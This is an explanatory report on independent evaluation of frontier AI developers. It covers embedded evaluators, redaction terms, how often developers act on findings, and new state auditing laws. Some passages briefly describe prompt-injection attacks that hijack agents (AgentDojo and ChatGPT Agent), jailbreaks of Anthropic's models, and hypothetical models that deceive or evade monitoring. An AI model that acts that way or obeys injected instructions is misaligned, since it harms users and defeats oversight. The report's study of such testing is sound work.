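The Forum's first condition is independence. An evaluator should control its own reports, not be owned or governed by frontier developers, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on its findings. METR and Transluce mostly meet this condition, although both rely on developers for computing power or free use of models. Accenture doesn't meet it, because it is a major customer of Anthropic.

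The second condition is to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them share how their conclusions differ. Anthropic comes closer to meeting it, because it has an evaluator for biological risks and METR has publicly disagreed with the company. OpenAI has more assessors, but its first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The four groups will mostly answer different questions, so they will do little to check one another's work.

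The third condition covers transparency. The Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Both developers can redact more than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

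METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasoned that the information could help other developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic couldn't stop METR from publishing that disagreement, but readers would need the redacted evidence to work out who was right.

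Evaluators who get deeper access may face more redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier METR review whose publication Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than evaluators with deeper access would have.

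A more serious gap in OpenAI's terms concerns models it uses only internally. Transluce will get access to at least one, but it can't publish any results about them. If that model turns out to be deceptive, Transluce can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but the public may learn nothing. The gap matters because the main reason for embedding evaluators was that models can be dangerous before release.

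Still, OpenAI's terms on what assessors can publish have improved. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. Its sample contract required written approval and made the contract's own terms confidential, so an assessor might not have been allowed to disclose them. Transluce can now publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

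The Forum's fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer has less reason to worry about funding, but it can still lose access. Transluce's published terms include a dispute procedure that ends with OpenAI's executives and the board committee. They include no protection against Transluce losing its next assignment over an unflattering report.

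The fifth condition is access equal to that of the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to come close. Transluce acknowledges that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends instead that evaluators get whatever access they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

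### Talking to employees

Critics have focused on how hard it will be for OpenAI's assessors to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to do so. She considers these conversations important because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

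Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a problem confidentially would probably give up.

Apollo is restricted in what it can publish even from approved conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a true account if the engineer's word is the only evidence and OpenAI won't confirm it.

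OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, argued that they already had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

### Is access enough?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter, not just access.

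For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying what its agents had done. They had so many transcripts and so little time that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. More access would have solved only some of these problems, because the investigators also needed more people and time.

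METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic showed it in October had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. An outsider with the same access as an employee will often have the same doubts.

Nor can outsiders easily check embedded work. If METR misread Anthropic's evidence, hardly anyone outside the company would be in a position to notice.

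### Why developers set limits

Some of the developers' worries are reasonable, because evaluators are smaller than the companies they test and may be easier to attack. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security.

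Security is one reason to embed outside evaluators at Larkfield. Remote testing requires Larkfield to send access credentials over the internet and trust the outside group to protect them. If the evaluators come to Larkfield's office, they can use its computers in a locked room, and Larkfield can log what they do.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because evaluators who work in a company's office may overhear things unrelated to their assignment. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors. Each has reason to worry that METR's staff might reveal its secrets to the other, even accidentally, or later work for a competitor. Waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor would help.

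Letting evaluators in also exposes developers to legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes about a failure at Larkfield could end up in court the same way. While embedding is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Such restrictions have respectable precedents, although this one might look like a way to exclude tough evaluators. Countries must agree to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. Bank inspectors in Europe work in secured offices and have read-only access to the relevant systems. Unlike Transluce, these inspectors have legal authority, and a bank can't cancel its supervision after a bad report.

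These worries justify secure rooms, background checks and redactions of training methods, but they are a weaker reason to ban evaluators from publishing any results about internal models. Larkfield might not want competitors to know how capable its next model is, but an evaluator could report that the model had evaded monitoring without explaining how Larkfield built it.

### Who can compete for access?

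Groups that a developer already knows have a large advantage in getting access. Before METR got wider access at Anthropic, it had reviewed the company's risk reports and tested its monitoring. By the time OpenAI announced its assessors, METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident and, according to METR's *Updates*, spent three weeks with Redwood testing OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI on several research projects. A newcomer can't build this kind of record without first getting access.

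Embedding also takes a lot of staff. The six people METR has at Anthropic are about a sixth of its reported workforce of 35, and it has further work to do at OpenAI. A group of eight could hardly spare six people for four months. Security requirements add to the expense. Accenture can provide the staff and meet the security requirements more easily than most nonprofits can, so the work may go to large firms that have other business with developers, which the Forum wants to avoid.

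The evaluators have little bargaining power, because one that refuses OpenAI's terms has no other way to examine its unreleased models, while OpenAI can ask another evaluator. In September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee, and in November it accepted less. Three leaders of Transluce signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce agreed to terms that don't meet the letter's standards. Both groups may have been right to accept, since they will learn more from limited access than from none and can tell the public about the limits.

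Evaluators tend to get weaker terms when they compete for access, unless they all insist on the same minimum or the law gives them a right to access. Competition among developers can improve the terms, as when Altman matched Anthropic's pledge.

Inside access can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer that grants it. The evaluator hires people for the work, learns systems that exist nowhere else, and needs the developer's permission to continue. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on the pilot while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage.

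## Do companies and governments act on the findings?

An evaluator working inside Larkfield can learn more about Heron than one working outside it, but neither can make Larkfield fix anything. The best count so far suggests that developers seldom respond to serious outside findings in a way the public can check, though nobody knows how often they fix problems without announcing it. The same count suggests that governments have almost never used those findings to force a change.

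### What the Belfer Center counted

Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, on November 18, 2026. The paper covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, an average of about 2.5 per report.

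The authors classed 211 findings (19%) as adverse. These were empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Of these, 179 also met the authors' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the authors found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

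The hazards come from the developers' own frameworks, so developers can't easily dismiss them as someone else's concern. But the frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so the 211 probably leave out most findings about problems such as bias in hiring advice.

A company counts as having responded to a finding only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented that step publicly, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose a university finds that Heron gives usable instructions for attacking a hospital's network. The table shows whether some things Larkfield might do next would count as a response.

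| What Larkfield does | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Retrains Heron and credits the university in the release notes | Yes |
| Retrains Heron and announces it without mentioning the university | No, because there is no attribution |
| Retrains Heron and thanks the university in a private email | No, because nothing is public |
| Blocks only the exact prompt that the university published, and credits it | Probably not, because the fix is too small for the problem |
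| Promises to take the finding seriously | No, because there is no specific step |
| Publishes evidence that the instructions don't work | No, even if Larkfield is right |

Governments did little better than companies. The authors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one of the 40 led to binding action. Because most of the policy uptake wasn't binding, the 19% isn't really comparable with the 14% of significant findings that got a company response.

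### How many fixes does the count miss?

Developers have several reasons to fix a problem without crediting the outsider who found it. A public credit can show attackers where to look, or give a lawyer evidence that the company knew about a flaw. Larkfield's own staff may also have found the problem first. The 86% therefore measures how often companies publicly account for their response, and the share of findings that had no effect must be lower. The authors find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond "attributably and verifiably".

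For more than half of the 179 findings to have led to a fix, developers would need to have quietly dealt with at least 65 (42%) of the 154 with no known fix. That is possible, especially for flaws that are easy to repair.

Some outside influence is also hard to see because it happens before any finding is published. OpenAI, for example, has outsiders review its methods for assessing risk. If a reviewer persuades OpenAI to run a harder test, and that test leads to a better safeguard, the public may never learn of the connection. If an evaluator finds a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, the published report may contain no adverse finding.

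The reports may also leave out bad news that nobody acted on. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over evaluators' publications. And a documented fix may not work. A company that announces a new filter gets credit for responding even if the filter is easy to evade.

The 86% figure also combines government institutes with universities and outside evaluators, which may get quite different treatment. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes independent evaluators as constructive partners who help developers judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. An institute that works this way might cause many changes but get public credit for few of them. A university that publishes without warning the developer may get more press coverage, but the developer may fix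 fewer of the problems it reports.

Outside evaluators' relationships with developers also vary. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, without the companies' involvement. Anyone can download many of these models, so even a willing developer couldn't fix the copies people already have.

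Rerunning the tests would be a better way to detect quiet fixes. Suppose an evaluator finds 40 minor ways around Heron's safeguards and reports 20 of them, chosen at random, to Larkfield. Three months later it tries all 40 again. If 15 of the reported ones and six of the unreported ones have stopped working, reporting probably accounts for about nine fixes, and Larkfield would have made the other six anyway. This method wouldn't depend on Larkfield's public statements. It would work only for minor flaws, though, because the evaluator couldn't ethically withhold a serious one.

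### Two findings that changed a product

In 2025, CAISI, the American government institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

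Developers should be quickest to act on findings like this. The flaws threatened OpenAI's own customers, a demonstration made them hard to dispute, and OpenAI could fix them without giving up a useful ability. If CAISI had found that the model was too good at biology, OpenAI would have had a much harder decision.

In the other case, an outside finding led to two models being taken off the market. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The government's letter contained no specific details of its concern.

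*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, says another company had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) and alerted officials who hadn't been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The order wasn't based on a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was riskier than other models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable on July 1 under an agreement.

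A government can act on an outside finding within hours or days if the finding reaches the right official. But Fable was off the market for nearly three weeks over one jailbreak, while most of the significant findings in the Belfer study had no documented company response that met the study's definition. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a flaw must be to justify a suspension, or who should check it first. The company that reported the jailbreak may also have had an interest in the outcome, and if a call to an official can remove a competitor's product, some callers will have bad motives.

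### Can a state sue over a finding?

State governments can also use findings in lawsuits. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit that tests online services, says that its *Fake Friend* research is helping Oregon's case and that Virginia is using its work against Elon Musk's companies. Both claims are the group's own, from a release carried by Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

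The group's newer tests show why such research could be useful in court. It used simulated child users to check OpenAI's promises about protecting children, and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful. The figure was 82% when the group used simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT also almost never notified parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, although OpenAI had promised it would.

A state that accuses a company of misleading the public has to show a gap between what the company said and what the product does, and an outside evaluator can measure that gap. The state doesn't need a law about AI or an agreed limit on risk. But a developer can avoid such a case by promising less. Lawsuits also take years, and the version of Heron at issue might be three versions out of date before a court decided anything.

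### What have developers promised?

Developers promise little about outside evaluation in their frameworks. In passages quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic says it will have outsiders run evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind says it will include them in its risk assessments "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Each developer thus decides when an outside evaluation is needed, before the question of acting on the results arises.

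Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They note that emerging legislation increasingly uses the frameworks to hold companies to account. But if a law only requires Larkfield to follow its own framework, and the framework promises outside evaluation "as appropriate", Larkfield could probably skip outside evaluation without breaking the law.

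A finding also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Suppose METR tells Larkfield's safety team that Heron can evade its monitoring. If the team can't delay the release, and the executives who can never have to record a decision, Larkfield may not act on the finding even though everyone who read it agreed with it.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American law has examples of most of these mechanisms.

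| Industry | Who raises the problem | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | If a company won't recall unsafe food, the FDA can order it to |
| Drugs | FDA inspectors | After a warning letter, the FDA expects a written plan of correction, normally within 15 working days |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors | The operator explains or disputes the violation, lists its corrections and gives a date for full compliance |
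| Cars | The manufacturer or the road safety regulator | The manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and must offer a free remedy |
| Auditing of public companies | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Criticisms of an audit firm's quality control become public if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months |

An outside evaluator normally has no such backing. If a university reports that Heron helps people attack hospitals, Larkfield doesn't have to reply, set a date for a fix or let the university check the fix.

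Most of the bodies in the table are regulators, and METR couldn't simply take over their powers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, is a closer comparison because it can only make recommendations. But when it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI could require Larkfield to fix a problem, dispute the finding or explain why it will do neither. This would take Larkfield little effort and would still let it reject a mistaken report. Someone would have to decide which evaluators could require a response, since otherwise anyone with a chatbot account could send Larkfield more demands than it could handle.

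The auditing board's 12-month rule would suit flaws that are dangerous to publish. Larkfield could repair Heron privately and avoid embarrassment, but only if it met the deadline and somebody checked the work. The public could then tell whether Larkfield had fixed the flaw.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds the example of civil aviation, where certain safety incidents must be reported and organisations and authorities share the information. Similar sharing would be useful in AI because a trick that defeats Heron's safeguards may well work on its rivals. The paper also explains that the comparisons are imperfect because AI changes quickly, and because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a clinical trial or the airworthiness of a plane. Fixes are also harder to confirm in AI. Larkfield may not know whether retraining has removed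 a dangerous ability or hidden it, whereas a car maker can be sure that it has replaced a faulty part.

### Is it worth adding more evaluators?

Suppose the existing evaluators find 20 serious flaws in Heron a year, and Larkfield fixes about three of them, or 14%, the share that got a documented response in the Belfer study. Twice as many evaluators might find 32 flaws rather than 40, because they would sometimes find the same ones, and Larkfield would fix four or five at the same rate. If Larkfield instead fixed half the flaws that the existing evaluators find, it would fix ten.

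The answer changes if developers make many quiet fixes. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true fix rate would be 57%. Larkfield would then fix about 11 of the 20 flaws. Doubling the number of evaluators would raise that number to about 18, while improving the fix rate to 75% would raise it only to 15. So a funder choosing between a new evaluation group and a campaign for a duty to respond would want to know how often developers make quiet fixes.

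More evaluators might also raise the fix rate. Larkfield could dismiss one university's result as a mistake, but would find that harder if two other groups got the same result with different methods. But many overlapping reports would take up the time of the engineers who make the fixes. Findings can also be useful when Larkfield does nothing. A hospital may choose a different model, or an insurer may charge more to cover Heron, and neither decision would appear in the Belfer count.

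*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes a more basic objection. It argues that evaluators assume companies may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. If Larkfield instead had to show that Heron was safe before releasing it, ignoring an evaluator's finding would delay the release. But evaluators can't yet supply that proof. The essay quotes the British institute's warning that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. A strict burden of proof might therefore stop the release of every frontier model. Some critics of evaluation would welcome that outcome, but most governments so far would not.

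## How does a private test become an official one?

A government can respond to outside findings one at a time, or it can make outside testing official by running a privately built test in its own institute, recommending the test in guidance, or requiring companies to hire someone to test them. The American state laws passed in 2026 regulate who may act as an official tester in some detail, but mostly leave the choice of tests to the tester or the developer.

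### From Gender Shades to a government test

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and in 2015 it released IJB-A, a collection of photographs that other researchers could use. Whittlestone and Clark describe the Gender Shades project as building on NIST's data and methods, though it did so partly by criticizing them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who ran the project, found that about 80% of the people in IJB-A had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program that failed on a third of those women and got everyone else right would have an overall error rate of about 1.5%.

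Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type. In 2018 they published results for three commercial products that classify gender from photographs. No product had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men, but all three did badly on darker-skinned women. Later that year, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested those products and tested two from other companies for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

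| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved, while Amazon and Kairos made about as many errors as the others originally had. If the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, so the first audit probably caused much of the change. But the three companies knew what the audit measured, and may have improved more on official portraits than on everyday photographs.

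In December 2019, NIST published a much larger study, testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. NIST mainly tested whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person, a different task from guessing gender. Many algorithms wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two different white people. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that developers could avoid it.

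Gender Shades couldn't have measured this because it had only about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, which make roughly 36,000 pairs. If a program wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, a test of that size would probably produce no errors. NIST could use photographs from visa applications, border crossings and arrests, which no university could have collected. Developers also gave NIST their software, including prototypes, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could test only what was on sale.

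Taking part in NIST's test was voluntary, and Amazon hadn't submitted its product. No company had to pass the test before selling its software. NIST took up the same concern about unequal errors as Gender Shades, but didn't use its photographs or its gender-guessing task. NIST's researchers had studied unequal errors before, so Gender Shades probably made the subject more urgent rather than introducing it.

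### Borrowed benchmarks and shared tools

In AI safety, government institutes have borrowed from outsiders more directly. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich in which emails and documents contain hidden instructions to the agent. The institute fixed some faults in the benchmark, added tasks such as downloading and running a malicious program, and worked with its British counterpart on new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in the benchmark.

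The institute then released its improved version for others to use. A developer that had relied on the original benchmark would have greatly underestimated the danger. This is also why a government shouldn't simply give an outside test official status. The benchmark was useful mainly as a starting point.

In September 2025, CAISI also compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which came from universities and companies. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that Princeton researchers collected and OpenAI later helped to check. A familiar benchmark lets readers compare the government's figures with those from other evaluators, but the benchmark's problems, such as leaked answers, also affect the government's results.

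The British institute has contributed more through tools. It released Inspect as free software in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, the method the model should use to attempt them and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the model and records what happens. A companion collection contains more than a hundred well-known benchmarks that Inspect can run, most of them by academics and companies. Since METR moved to Inspect, one of the best-known private tests has depended on government software. This arrangement lets outsiders choose what to measure and makes their results easier to compare, but a bug in Inspect could affect many groups at once.

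NIST's guidance is voluntary and has continued through changes of policy. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan later that year recommended that NIST support an "AI evaluations ecosystem". According to the paper, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom required developers to use the evaluation tools their governments had built.

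The EU has put more pressure on developers through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, with two main exceptions. Larkfield could go without external evaluators if Heron was similarly safe to a model that had already been through the code's risk assessment, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search. If the search failed, Larkfield would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

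The code does not require any particular test. Its exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is fair to those that really tried, but it means a shortage of evaluators can reduce outside testing even under an official regime.

### Who must hire an auditor in the United States?

Illinois has the only state law that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks.

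The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But Larkfield would choose the auditor, and no official would have to approve the choice.

Larkfield would also write the framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no test or passing score. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to give Heron 40 hacking tasks and to delay Heron's release if it solves more than 30. An auditor would have to report any finding that Larkfield had skipped the tasks, but wouldn't have to judge whether the tasks were any good or whether 30 was a sensible limit.

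Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish it and send it to two state offices, but can first redact trade secrets and security details. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials could fine Larkfield up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, but might not know what Larkfield has redacted.

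California did nearly the reverse with SB 813, which its governor signed on September 9, 2026. The law creates official evaluators that nobody has to hire. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also consider existing standards and good practice, including what auditors have published. A private test could therefore gain some official standing when the state designates the group that uses it.

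The IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Larkfield's main legal reason to hire one would be protection in court. If someone sued over harm from Heron, an audit under a standard identified through the new law would be relevant evidence but wouldn't decide the case.

The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill would originally have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later draft, which California Assembly staff analysed, would have had a state commission write minimum standards for obeying the law and advanced standards for safety. Legislators dropped both ideas.

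Removing the legal presumption may have been wise, because it would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a careless developer, though it would also have created strong demand for certificates. Without the state standards, however, buyers may struggle to compare results from different IVOs. *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor, so a nonprofit that promotes independent verification helped write the rules for it.

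A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary test of Heron's hacking ability would probably fall outside it. An early draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

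Connecticut's pilot goes furthest in turning private tests into official ones. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs under a law that takes effect in October 2027. According to the bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose ways to measure it. If the state approves the application, the private group verifies models against the standard it wrote.

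Suppose an applicant proposes that a medical chatbot should give dangerous advice in no more than one in 10,000 conversations. Officials would have to decide whether that limit is strict enough and whether the applicant can measure it. If the evaluator found no dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000. The evaluator would need around 30,000 conversations without dangerous advice to be 95% confident that the chatbot meets the limit.

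If a private party sued a developer over a harm within the approved scope, the developer could use its model's verification as evidence. The developer couldn't do so against the attorney general or a state agency. The commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes a harm that the programme was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were to blame. This risk gives IVOs a reason to be careful, which California's designation criteria don't clearly do.

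| State law | Who must have an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluator? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | No one; the developer chooses within legal limits | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No one | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No one | The same agency keeps a compulsory register | January 2029 |
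| Connecticut pilot | No one | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | October 2027 to March 2031 |

No state yet combines a duty to hire an evaluator with official approval of evaluators. Illinois could end up with weak auditors, and California and Connecticut with well-qualified ones who have few customers. Among states at an earlier stage, Kalkar and colleagues list Virginia, where a law commissions a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful, and Ohio, where a bill would create a voluntary licence.

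State laws can still affect developers across the country. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, and anyone can read an audit report published under Illinois law.

### What are Congress and the White House planning?

In June 2026, members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. The legal protection would make it easier for small groups to enter the field, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it would also remove a reason to be careful.

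In July, legislators from both parties turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill set duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have needed an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved that summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

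That month, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for more: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws (ARI, 2026). The coalition worried that companies might otherwise write the rules and then hire someone to confirm that they had followed them. Illinois requires something close to this.

The proposals had changed considerably by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they rely on the state:

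- Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of these proposals had become law by December 4, and the White House may act before any of them does. Its task force on superintelligence has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. This probably sets a deadline for what companies promised in the White House Accord. The short deadline favours evaluators that developers already know.

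CAISI has been testing models by agreement. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Carvao supported the testing but warned that without legal limits, a voluntary review could gradually become a licensing regime. Seven months later, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect formalising what the administration already does. In that case an official practice would become compulsory with little involvement from private tests or evaluators.

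### What would a regulatory market look like?

Hadfield and Clark want private evaluators to have a much larger role than any of these laws gives them. In the regulatory market they propose, a government decides the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The private regulators can impose requirements on their customers and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. The government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

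The plan is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures are too slow and lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that set standards decide questions of value, such as what counts as fair, without the public having a say. In a regulatory market, elected governments would answer those questions and private firms would compete to find the best methods.

In one example, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that all try to ensure that face recognition software works similarly well for different groups. Three check whether the training photographs are representative, three run statistical tests on the software in use, and one asks panels of people, like juries, to judge whether the treatment was fair. One country might license all seven, while another might not trust the panels. A company could then pick a regulator licensed in every country where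 it wants to sell.

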